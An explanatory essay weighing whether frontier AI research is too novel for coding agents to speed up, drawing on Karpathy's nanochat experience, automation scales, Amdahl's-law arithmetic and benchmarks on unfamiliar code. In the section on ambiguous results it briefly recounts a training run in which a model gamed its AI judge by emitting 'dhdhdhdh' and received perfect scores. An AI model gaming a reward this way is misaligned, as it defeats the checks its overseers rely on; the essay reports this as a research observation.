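# Whether frontier machine-learning research is too novel for AI assistants to help

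## What frontier research work consists of and what the question asks

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their researchers try to make each model better than the last, and they now do much of that work with AI assistants that write code, start experiments and process the results. How much these assistants help also matters outside the labs, because a company whose models speed up its own research can use the time saved to build better models.

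One argument for expecting only modest help starts from the nature of the work. AI models learn from examples, and researchers at a frontier lab spend much of their time on things for which few examples exist: new architectures, in-house software that outsiders never see, experiments with unclear results. AI assistants should therefore be worth less to them than to a programmer who builds ordinary websites. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, voiced a version of this argument in October 2025, when he called AI agents "slop", though he reversed his view of agents two months later, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

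### From an idea to a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the model predicts the next word of a text well. Researchers call its prediction error the loss, and lower is better. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model wastes computation on long documents because it compares every new word with every earlier one. The researcher then thinks of a new rule for skipping most of those comparisons.

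The rule begins as a few lines of mathematics. Turning it into code is difficult because the code has to run fast on specialised chips and fit the lab's existing training software. The researcher then trains two small models on the same data, one with the rule and one without. Perhaps the loss with the rule is suspiciously low, and after a day of searching the researcher finds an indexing error that gives the model access to the words it should be predicting. Once the bug is fixed, the loss is 0.3 percent lower with the rule than without it, but two runs of the same model from different random starting points can differ by about that much. So the researcher repeats the comparison from several starting points and at several model sizes to see whether the gain is real and whether it shrinks as models grow.

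If the gain holds up, colleagues weigh the rule against other candidates for the next large training run, which may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Engineers do trial runs before committing that much hardware. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* distinguishes a smoke run, which checks only that the parts of the pipeline connect, from a canary run, which uses the real data and configuration under strict limits to check, for example, that the loss falls as it should. The large run then needs constant attention. The team that trained OPT-175B, a language model Meta released in 2022, spent large parts of the day watching the loss curves and the state of the machines. They paused unstable runs, restarted from saved copies, reduced the size of the training steps and replaced faulty hardware. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also describes monitoring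 large runs as a matter of rules of thumb and improvised interventions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account of how an improvement gets into one of the company's core models. Researchers design it, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge it into the main run. A failure at any step can delay the whole process. OpenAI therefore expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. This is a reason to ask about novelty even if novel work fills only a small part of the week today, because it could limit how fast research goes once AI has made everything else quick.

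### Phases of research and levels of automation

Saying where AI helps requires a list of the tasks that make up the research. Economists who study automation usually rely on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks, but its entries are too broad. For the occupation closest to a lab researcher's, the first task listed is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which describes nearly everything a lab researcher does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six phases. Three researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, compiled it from the literature and from brainstorming. They split a task when they thought AI might take over its parts at very different times. OpenAI has since used the same phases to classify what its own researchers do with AI.

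| Phase | What it covers | Example task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choose whether to scale up a recipe for post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Work out the rule for skipping comparisons and specify a fair test of it |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the code for the experiment |
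| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watch a training run and restore it when something goes wrong |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Judge whether a gain of 0.3 percent is real |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Write a memo on the main results |

The Decide phase and parts of Design and Analyze draw on what people in the field call research taste, which is skill at choosing which ideas are worth trying and judging what a result means. Epoch AI's researchers made especially fine divisions among the tasks that need taste, because people disagree about how well AI does them.

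They also rated each task by how much current AI automates it, on a scale from 0 to 5:

- **Level 0:** AI adds nothing.
- **Level 1:** AI is occasionally handy for looking something up, brainstorming or polishing a text, but the work goes on as before.
- **Level 2:** AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of the driving and reviews everything.
- **Level 3:** AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the judgement calls and joins the pieces.
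- **Level 4:** AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves.
- **Level 5:** AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

The ratings are the researchers' own impressions, and Epoch AI publishes the work as its authors' view rather than the organisation's. But the scale is useful even to someone who distrusts the ratings, because a task that AI cannot do alone may still be at level 3 or 4 on the scale from 0 to 5.

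### Autocomplete, chat and coding agents

How much help a researcher can expect also depends on the tool. Autocomplete, the original form of GitHub Copilot, suggests the next few words or lines while a programmer types. A chatbot answers questions, and the user copies code and error messages between the chat window and the project. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, reads files, writes and runs code, and acts on the results over many steps.

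In the example above, autocomplete could have finished a line of the new rule. A chatbot could have explained an error message the researcher pasted in. An agent could have searched the lab's code for the indexing slip, corrected it and rerun the small experiment, all from a single request. This difference matters for novel work because a chatbot's user has to know which pieces of unfamiliar code to show it, whereas an agent with the right permissions can look for them, run a test and correct its own wrong guesses. Findings about autocomplete or chat therefore do not apply to agents without further evidence.

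All three kinds of tool use a model with a knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing published could be in its training data. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, built a test around this limit. They asked agents to discover a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The paper introducing that technique was too recent to be in the models' training data, so the agents were in roughly the same position as the people who invented it.

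A cutoff limits what a model learned in training, but an agent can still open a newer paper or a file of private code and work from it. Researchers call material out-of-distribution when it differs from a model's training examples in a way that may lower the model's performance. Only tests can show how far performance falls when the agent can read the unfamiliar material.

### Three kinds of novelty

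People who say frontier research is too novel for AI may be referring to any of several difficulties, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

With method novelty, the idea or algorithm itself is new, so there is no earlier implementation to imitate. An example is writing the first working version of the rule for skipping comparisons. A model may know many published schemes for the same purpose and could mistakenly produce one of them instead of the one the researcher described.

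Private context means code, tools and past results that exist only inside one organisation, so they are absent from public training data. A lab researcher encounters it when fitting the same rule into the in-house training software, which may split a model across thousands of chips using unpublished conventions. Some of this context may not be in the code, such as a colleague's memory that a similar idea failed last spring. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* lists the need for close familiarity with implementation details among the factors that might prevent automation in practice.

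The 0.3 percent gain is an example of outcome ambiguity, where a result leaves unclear whether the idea worked. An agent can keep retrying a failing program until it passes a test, but no automatic check can determine whether a small improvement at small scale justifies including the idea in a very expensive run.

By contrast, all three difficulties are minor when a programmer adds a password-reset page to an online shop. Public code contains many examples of such pages, the frameworks are standard and well documented, and a few automated tests can show whether the reset link arrives and works.

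New ideas, private context and ambiguous results also occur separately. A bank's thirty-year-old payment system is full of private context, though its methods are old and its tests are clear. Tuning a well-known algorithm can give ambiguous results even though it involves no new idea. Private context, at least, is therefore not unique to AI labs, and anyone whose argument rests mainly on it has to show that labs have more of it than other firms, or a kind that is harder for an agent to learn from.

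### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim in the debate is that AI cannot do the novel parts of research alone. Its measure is unaided success, meaning that an agent completes a delegated task without human intervention. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that agents did this in October 2026 for 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An agent that cannot complete any novel task unaided can still save the researcher a great deal of time.

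A farming comparison in *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much helping people differs from working without them. If people stopped all farm work tomorrow, output would fall to nothing despite all the tractors and combine harvesters, yet these machines clearly help farmers. Cotra uses the word "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep a sector going without people. Cotra sets a far higher bar for full automation of AI research, which requires that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress.

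The claim that AI does not help a researcher do the novel parts is much stronger than the claim that AI cannot do them alone. The stronger claim places such tasks at level 0 or 1 on Epoch AI's scale, while the weaker one rules out only level 5. The appropriate measure of help is speedup, the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A task that falls from ten hours to four has a speedup of 2.5, even if the researcher had to step in a dozen times. A speedup of 1 means no help, and a speedup below 1 means that explaining the task and repairing the output took more time than they saved.

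The last claim, that labs gain less overall from AI than ordinary firms do, depends on more than whether AI helps with novel work. Even if AI were useless for novel work, labs could gain more than ordinary firms if they gained enough on the rest of their work. AI could also help a good deal with novel work and still benefit ordinary firms more. The claim concerns how much AI speeds up people's work, which differs from how much it speeds up a lab's progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates this difference with a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to new discoveries. If only labour speeds up, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the labour speedup, so researchers would have to work nine times as fast to make discoveries three times as fast. Researchers' own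 work may therefore have sped up a lot even in a lab whose overall progress has barely sped up.

A comparison of AI labs with ordinary firms has to account for the labs' advantages, one of which is staff who are fluent with AI tools. Lab researchers are skilled programmers who know how these models behave. At OpenAI, they use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and their use is growing faster than that of the company's other teams.

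The other advantage is early access to models, since a lab can use a new model internally before releasing it. OpenAI's researchers were running experiments with its Astra model in July and August 2026, while the company was still working on the model's safeguards. But on August 7, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company confined it to more secure research environments, and the computing power allotted to Astra-class experiments fell by 59 percent in the following week. Monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the agent work it covers, according to an OpenAI estimate reported by the newsletter The Rundown AI.

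An invented example shows what it would take for novelty to cancel these advantages. Suppose a lab researcher spends 40 percent of the week on novel work that AI does not speed up at all, and the other 60 percent on work that AI makes four times as fast. The same week's work now takes 0.40 + 0.60/4 = 0.55 of a week, a speedup of 1.8. A programmer at an ordinary firm spends only 10 percent of the week on work that AI does not speed up but, with less practice and an older model, does the rest only twice as fast. That week's work takes 0.10 + 0.90/2 = 0.55 of a week, the same speedup. If AI also made the resistant work a third faster for both of them, the lab researcher's speedup would rise to 2.2 and the programmer's to 1.9, so even modest help with novel work would put the lab ahead.

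## Why novelty might reduce the help, and why it might not

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy argued that novelty is a serious obstacle. He had just released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small imitation of ChatGPT. In a tweet that Simon Willison (2025) quotes, he called the agents Claude Code and Codex "net unhelpful" for the project.

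Karpathy explained that agents do well on boilerplate, or routine code, because their training data contains many examples of it. Nanochat was unusual and tightly arranged, and the agents kept treating it as an ordinary program. In his main example, eight chips train one model together and have to combine their gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts each weight. The PyTorch library has a standard component for this, Distributed Data Parallel (DDP). Karpathy had written his own routine, but the agents kept pushing him to use DDP. They also added error handling that he did not need and called outdated functions.

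Patel said that people watch an agent build a whole web application and imagine a million such agents inside OpenAI or DeepMind, all looking for small improvements to model architecture. If agents are unusually bad at that kind of code, he argued, AI will speed up AI research less than those people expect. Karpathy agreed, and gave this as a reason for his own longer timelines. He said that models are "not very good at code that has never been written before", and that researchers are trying to write such code.

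This is one expert's impression of one project, and nanochat is a poor example of a novel method because Karpathy already knew how to build it and, as Patel pointed out, its architectural tweaks probably came from published papers. Karpathy replied that models have some knowledge of such tweaks but cannot fit them into a program with its own style and assumptions.

He also got real help from AI on the same project. He used autocomplete throughout, and he let models write more freely on a report generator, which was close to boilerplate, and on a tokenizer, the program that splits text into units for the model. He was rewriting the tokenizer in Rust, which was fairly new to him, but he fully understood the Python version and had tests to catch mistakes. So the help varied with how common the code was and how easily he could check it. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that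 after Karpathy changed his mind that December, he could not remember when he had last corrected a model.

### The pull towards common patterns

A language model learns to predict text, so the code that occurs most often in its training data has the most influence on what it writes. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) extracted memorised snippets from code models and found that the models were more likely to have memorised types of snippet that were more frequent in the training data, with an odds ratio of 3.17. If a researcher's program looks like thousands of public programs except in one place, the common version remains a likely prediction there too, which would explain why the agents kept returning to DDP.

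Karpathy suspects that agents would handle unusual code better if they remembered less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that knowledge is the problem. He thinks it is reasonable for a model to assume at first that nobody writes their own version of DDP, and that the fault lies in keeping the assumption after the user has corrected it. A researcher can correct a wrong first guess in one sentence, but an agent that repeats the mistake after being corrected can waste more time than it saves.

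Some models of early 2025 did have habits of this kind. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer applied. One puzzle described a pair of permanently infertile rabbits, whose number stays the same. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile and calculated the Fibonacci growth pattern. Another puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model treated this as a typing error.

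To rule out simple misreading, the researchers also scored the models on only the attempts in which the early reasoning reflected the altered condition. They then measured how much of the reasoning resembled the solution to the original problem. Accuracy held steady until that share reached about 40 percent, then fell sharply. But these problems were deliberately designed to mislead, and the models had no way to test their answers.

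Recall still influences much newer models. The benchmark *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks agents to write a whole program from a specification, where the original program is public. It measures overlap as the share of 12-token sequences in the agent's code that also occur in the original (a token is a short unit of text). For three models, the overlap exceeded half on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks. Even heavy overlap was far from guaranteeing that the program worked.

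Novelty also makes a request longer. A programmer can ask for a password-reset page in a few words because the model can fill in the standard details, but a researcher has to spell out a new rule in full. Karpathy complained that describing a change in English took too much typing, when he could go to the right line, type a few letters and let autocomplete finish. Mowshowitz has the same problem with his writing, because he could often have done a task himself in the time it takes to explain it to a model.

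The usual reply is that new methods consist mostly of familiar parts. The rule for skipping comparisons in a long document may need twenty lines with no precedent, but the code that loads the data, multiplies the matrices and plots the loss is standard. In *CHIMERA*, Sternlicht and Hope (2025) call the recombination of existing concepts a hallmark of human innovation and collect examples from AI papers.

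Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ramón Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation*, tried to measure how much research recombines existing elements. They had a language model sort 7,483 machine-learning conference papers into themes, domains and methods. The model could break 99.5 percent of the papers down into elements on the resulting lists, but it could reconstruct only 16.4 percent of the titles from those elements alone. Neither figure is very informative. The lists held more than 2,000 elements drawn from the same papers, so they were almost certain to cover nearly all of them. A reconstruction counted only if enough of its words matched the real title, so a correct idea in different words could fail. The low figure also matters less for coding help than it appears to, because a researcher who asks an agent to build a new method has already supplied the idea.

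Agents can also use familiar tools to deal with unfamiliar material. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave agents simple problems to solve in deliberately obscure languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote the Brainfuck code directly and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program to generate the code. The generated version was thirteen times as long as the first and passed all the tests. When the researchers banned this method, the two strongest agents solved fewer than half as many Brainfuck problems.

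Being able to run code probably matters a great deal here. An earlier test, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), allowed models at most five rounds of feedback, and even the best model solved only about a tenth of the problems in any of these languages. The agent's skill also matters. When Sharma and colleagues described the Python trick in words to three weaker agents, it barely helped. Ready-made helper code greatly improved two of them and did little for the third. The reply about familiar parts therefore applies best to strong agents. Also, because the problems were elementary, Brainfuck tests strange notation rather than new ideas.

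The pull can also help a lab. Ryan Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes an OpenAI software project in which agents copied whatever patterns the project already contained, including bad ones. Once a lab has used its own version of DDP in fifty places, an agent may copy it without a reminder. A new method has no such examples when it is first used, so the pull should be strongest then.

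A fair test would give agents two equally difficult components, one conventional and one that breaks a convention, with all the code visible and one clear instruction to respect the design. If the agents kept restoring the conventional version, that would support Karpathy's explanation. If one instruction were enough to prevent this, researchers would lose only minutes to the tendency. Mistakes that resembled no common pattern would suggest another cause, such as difficulty.

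### Missing knowledge of private code

A model that has no information about a lab's in-house functions can only guess their names, inputs and side effects, and its guesses tend to follow public libraries that do similar things. In two groups of experiments, giving the model the documentation solved only part of the problem.

In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used two recently released libraries as stand-ins for private ones and gave models an exact description of every function a task required. In one case, a multiplication function needed at least one input in the library's own array format, according to its description, but the model passed it ordinary data. In another case, the model gave only one input to a function that needs three.

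Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Execution*, found similar errors with the same libraries. One model called an averaging function that did not exist. Another passed arrays with mismatched shapes from one function to the next, and in a third case the model used a sum where the task called for a mean. The researchers concluded that documentation helps a model pick the right functions but helps much less with using them correctly.

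These experiments used models older or smaller than frontier models, and the models did not run the code they wrote. All the mistakes described here ended in an error message or a failed test, which a coding agent would have seen and could have acted on. Li and colleagues propose a system that uses this feedback. It runs the code, records what went wrong and consults those notes on later tasks, which raised success rates by 18 percentage points on average. This approach would miss errors that neither stop the program nor fail a test, and research code often has few tests.

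Karpathy himself gave a reason to expect private code to be a smaller obstacle than it seems. He compared what a model learned in training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text in its context window to working memory. By that comparison, an agent has better access to the contents of a private file it has just opened than to those of a public file it saw only in training.

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI started with an empty code repository in August 2025. Five months later, it held about a million lines, all written by Codex. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Codex could not have learned this code in training, because the code did not yet exist.

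Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked the tools and structure they needed. The engineers tried one large instruction file, but it crowded out the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a map of about a hundred lines that points to more detailed documents. They also moved more and more knowledge into the repository, because agents can't see decisions that exist only in a chat thread or a colleague's head.

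The example shows that an agent can work well on code that no outsider has seen. It is much weaker evidence about a research codebase that grew over years, where people rely on undocumented shortcuts and memories of failed experiments. Lopopolo's team was building a conventional product and designed the repository for agents from the first day. He says "boring" technologies are easier for agents, partly because they are well represented in the training data, and he warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without a similar investment. A blog post by the hosting company Render relays an OpenAI speaker's account of a harder case, in which Codex had to work out for itself how the pieces of OpenAI's own large codebase fit together.

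Labs can also train models on their private code. Google trained a version of its Gemini model on about a trillion tokens of internal data. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* reports a blind comparison across 29,000 Google developers. The customised model needed 23 percent fewer iterations per turn than the baselines, and its code had a survival rate about 17 percent higher. The result covers Google's developers as a whole, so it does not show how much researchers gained.

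Android Authority reports that Google cannot publicly release models trained on its own code, so those models would give Google an advantage that its customers lack. Mann's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that Meta asked engineers to write at least one code change a week for its models to learn from. Other firms can do something similar if they have the money and expertise. According to a talk published by AI Engineer (2025), the trading firm Jane Street decided to train its own models after finding public ones weak at OCaml, a little-used programming language, and at the firm's custom tools. But training helps most with conventions that stay the same for months, so an agent still has to read the code that a researcher wrote this morning.

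A lab could test how much private context matters by giving one agent a public project and a private project of similar difficulty, then widening its access to the private one in steps. If the agent did worse on the private project but caught up once it could read and run the code, the lack of private context would be easy to fix. If it caught up only after receiving internal notes, the missing knowledge would lie outside the code. If a gap still remained, that would suggest the private project was harder in some other way. Google's comparison is mild evidence that training on a codebase helps, even at a company whose tools already work with that codebase.

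### Results that no automatic check can settle

Ambiguous outcomes could reduce the help both when a lab trains the model and when a researcher uses it. Much of a coding model's skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the steps that led to success. This requires an automatic way to score each attempt. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposes that tasks are easier for AI to learn when their results are easier to verify. He lists five properties that make verification useful for training, which the table applies roughly to the password-reset page and the 0.3 percent gain from the previous section.

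| Property | Password-reset page | Small training run | Putting the idea in the large run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People agree on what counts as good | Yes | Mostly, since lower loss is better | Often not |
| Checking is fast | Seconds | Hours or days | Weeks |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | As many as the chips allow | No |
| The check tracks real quality closely | Yes | Not when the gain is as small as random variation | Uncertain, with only one run |
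| The score has degrees | Partly, through the number of tests passed | Yes | Yes, but many changes affect it at once |

Karpathy made a similar argument in a November 2025 post, which Willison quotes. He wrote that an AI can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward. For other tasks, according to the copy of the post on MarketNews, a model has to rely on weaker means such as imitation, or on skills that happen to carry over from what it could practise. He therefore expected creative and strategic work to lag.

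A lab could use another model to judge the unclear cases, but Karpathy told Patel about a training run in which this went wrong. The scores suddenly jumped to perfect because the model's answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judging model rated as certainly correct. Engineers can train the judge to reject that string, but Karpathy expects there will always be other strings that it wrongly accepts.

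In daily use, an agent with a failing test can keep trying until the test passes. But if the result is a 0.3 percent gain that may be chance, the agent has no clear point at which to stop, and a researcher has to look at the evidence and decide whether the gain is real.

However, many machine-learning experiments do produce a numerical result. In *Engineer Two*, Conner describes a research agent Karpathy built that tries ideas and keeps those that reduce a single number. Wei gives Google's AlphaEvolve as a larger example. It proposes many candidate solutions, scores them automatically and improves on the best. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones, and it has produced several mathematical innovations. These results were new, so AI can produce something nobody has written before when its attempts can be scored automatically. This counts against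 the broadest reading of Karpathy's remark about new code.

A measured gain can still be due to chance. Suppose chance shifts measured gains with a standard deviation of 0.3 percent, and an agent tries 100 worthless changes. The best of them will appear to improve the model by about 0.75 percent on average. If the agent repeats each comparison nine times and averages the results, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 percent and the best false gain to about 0.25 percent, but this takes nine times as much computing. An agent can run these repeats overnight without help, so AI can reduce ambiguity caused by noise. But small runs alone cannot prove that a gain will hold in a model a thousand times larger.

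Researchers who use no AI also have to wait for runs and interpret ambiguous results. Ambiguity therefore lowers the speedup from AI only if interpreting results takes the researcher's own time and AI does not shorten that work. An agent may shorten it by gathering earlier results and drawing the right plots, even if the researcher makes the final decision.

The most direct test would be to take the improvements that agents recommend and the ideas that researchers choose from the same small runs, and rerun both at larger scale. If the agents' choices failed more often, that would show that agents handle ambiguity worse than researchers do, while equal failure rates would show that the research itself is hard. A lab could also remove the automatic score from a task that agents do well and measure how much their results worsen.

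### How the parts of the work combine

The earlier comparison of a lab researcher with a programmer at an ordinary firm is one case of a general formula for how the speedups on different kinds of work combine:

overall speedup = 1 / Σ(share of time / speedup on that share)

The shares are those of a week without AI, and Σ means the sum over all kinds of work. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only parts of it speed up. The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

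| | Familiar work | Novel work | Time left after AI | Overall speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary firm | 80% at 3× | 20% at 1.2× | 0.433 | 2.31× |
| Lab, same speedups | 50% at 3× | 50% at 1.2× | 0.583 | 1.71× |
| Lab, with its advantages | 50% at 5× | 50% at 1.5× | 0.433 | 2.31× |

With the same tools and skill as the ordinary firm, the lab gains clearly less, as the argument from novelty predicts. Its fluent staff and early access to models then make up the difference. How much these two advantages help depends on which work they speed up. If they raised only the speedup on familiar work, from 3 to 5, the lab's overall speedup would be 1.94. If they raised only the speedup on novel work, from 1.2 to 1.5, it would be 2.00. The smaller increase helps more because novel work takes up most of the time that remains.

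Doubling the lab's speedup on familiar work would raise its overall speedup from 2.31 to 2.61, while doubling its speedup on novel work would raise it to 3.75. If novel work made up 40 percent of the total, the lab's overall speedup would be 2.59, higher than the firm's, and at 60 percent it would be 2.08. If instead Karpathy's complaint held for all novel work, so that AI made that work neither faster nor slower, the lab's fivefold speedup on familiar work would still give it an overall speedup of 1.67. That may be too pessimistic, since Karpathy still found autocomplete useful on nanochat. Mowshowitz likewise thinks that answers to questions and help with debugging can noticeably speed up AI research, even when agents cannot write large blocks of the code.

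The formula also shows how novel work becomes the bottleneck. In the last row of the table, novel work filled half the week before AI and fills 77 percent of the remaining time with AI. Even if familiar work took no time, the overall speedup would be only threefold. OpenAI expects that the hardest tasks to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, which fits this pattern.

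This shift can make survey estimates of the speedup too low. Researchers who already use AI might truthfully report that they spend 77 percent of their time on novel work. Putting that figure into the formula would give a speedup of 1.79 instead of the true 2.31, because the formula needs the shares from a week without AI. With shares from a week that includes AI, the speedup is the weighted average 0.23 × 5 + 0.77 × 1.5, which is 2.31.

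## Tests on unfamiliar code and newly published methods

The calculations so far used invented speedups for novel work. Controlled tests can't provide measured ones, because nearly all of them score what an agent finishes on its own. But they can show whether agents do worse on unfamiliar material, and how much of that gap closes when someone gives them what they were missing.

A low score alone does not show why an agent failed. An agent may fail to rebuild a method from a month-old paper because it has never seen an implementation. But the method may also be hard for anyone, the job may take forty hours of steady work, or the paper may omit a setting that nobody could guess. Changing one thing at a time can separate these explanations. If the method is hard, the agent should do just as badly on an equally hard method from 2019. If the job is too long, the agent should manage the pieces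 one by one. If a setting is missing, supplying it should fix the problem. Few tests include such comparisons.

Many results are also old. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that a test researchers ran only once shows how the models of that time performed. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions that researchers have rerun, the best score rose from 17 percent in October 2024 to 64 percent in February 2026. Scores from early 2025 are therefore poor evidence about the agents lab researchers use now, though comparisons within those tests can still show why agents failed.

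### The same problems in common and rare languages

In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) gave models the same programming problems in nine languages to hold difficulty constant. Python and Java each have about 20 million public repositories on GitHub. Racket, the rarest of five less common languages, has about 22,000. The other two languages, Gleam and MoonBit, are so new that GitHub held only 560 and 7 repositories for them before March 2024, the latest known training cutoff among the models in the study.

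Each model received a function's description and first line, and had to complete it so that it passed a set of tests. On the hardest 227 problems, GPT-4o succeeded 78 percent of the time in Python, 32 percent in Racket and about 1 percent in the new languages Gleam and MoonBit. The problems were the same in every language, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop. About two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in the two new languages were syntax errors, which break the language's grammar and stop the code from running. On easier problems the models scored up to 20 percent in these languages, partly because some answers look the same in a familiar language. For example, the formula for the volume of a cube is identical in MoonBit and Java.

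The researchers then tried several ways to teach the models the new languages. The table shows success rates on the hardest problems.

| Model | Help | Gleam | MoonBit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | None | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | Five similar code examples | 1.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | Relevant documentation | 2.2% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | None | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | Training on functions paired with descriptions | 3.0% | 10.9% |
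| Qwen 2.5 Coder | Training on whole code files and documentation | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | The same, with instruction-following added back | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The last two rows start from the plain version of Qwen, which was not trained to follow instructions. To add that skill, the researchers subtracted the original plain model's weights from those of its instruction-following version, then added the difference to the newly trained model. The resulting model's score in MoonBit was about the same as the ordinary Qwen model's score in Racket (33 percent), but less than half that model's score in Python (71 percent). The training data was only 28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit, far less than the private code a large company has.

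So unfamiliarity alone can make a model nearly useless, and giving it material to read helps much less than training it. But the study used models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, which could not run their code. A compiler would have reported every syntax error, and Claude Opus 4.6's success in Brainfuck suggests that a current agent would recover much of the loss in Gleam. Testing a current agent on the same problems with and without a compiler would show how much of the loss it recovers.

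Because the problems were routine, the study is better evidence about private context than about new methods. It is also a harder test than working with a lab's private code, since a lab's training software typically consists of unfamiliar functions in a language the model already knows, usually Python.

### Giving the agent the idea

An agent can help with a new method if it can turn the researcher's idea into working code. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to less than 3 by inventing new training algorithms and making better use of the hardware.

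In each of 19 tasks, an agent started from the script behind one record and tried to match the next. Its score was the share of the human improvement that it recovered:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

If the old record was 10 minutes, the next record was 8 and the agent reached 9.2, its share would be 0.8 of the 2 minutes saved, or 40 percent. The agent worked either without hints or with one or more of three kinds: pseudocode (a code-like outline of the change), a description in ordinary language, and a short imitation of a research paper. The table gives average results for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was usually the best of four models. The ranges cover five ways of organising the agent's repeated attempts.

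| Hint | Share of the human improvement recovered |
| --- | --- |
| None | Less than 20% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| Ordinary description | 16–26% |
| Imitation paper | 12–25% |
| All three | 24–46% |

A description of the idea in words helped o3-mini little, if at all. Pseudocode at least doubled its result, but the agent still achieved less than half of the improvement. Its main weakness was therefore implementing ideas, and a researcher who described a change in a paragraph would have had to write most of the difficult code alone.

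Novelty may not have caused this weakness. Many of the winning scripts were already public, and some may have been in the models' training data. One record depended on FlexAttention, a PyTorch component released in August 2024 that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 may never have seen. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models an explanation of FlexAttention with examples, both did slightly worse, and o3-mini's share fell from 10 to 6 percent. Either lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle, or the models could not use new knowledge in a complicated program.

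Another experiment shows how errors build up. When o3-mini started from the human script for the second record, it recovered about 60 percent of the next improvement. When it started from its own attempt at that script, it recovered only about 20 percent, and one step later it recovered nothing. The idea was equally new in both cases, so the loss came from building on flawed earlier work. A researcher who corrects the code after each step would avoid much of this loss. The test did not include a group of programmers working from the same hints, which would show how hard the steps are for people.

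AI systems have since improved the contest's record. *Aster* (2026) describes a system that cut it from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, after two other AI systems had made improvements of 0.9 and 1.3 percent. Aster did this by refining low-level chip code and removing repeated calculations. The tuning was minor, but no earlier script contained it. By contrast, the agents of early 2025 usually fell far short of known records even with instructions.

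### From single functions to whole papers

ResearchCodeBench has models fill in the core code of recent machine-learning papers, some of which came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025) is similar and uses 100 functions from 36 papers on language processing. The model receives the paper's description of an algorithm and the surrounding code, then writes the missing function, which has to pass ten test cases. Both benchmarks set short tasks and supply most of the context, so failures are more likely to come from the method itself than when an agent has to rebuild a whole project.

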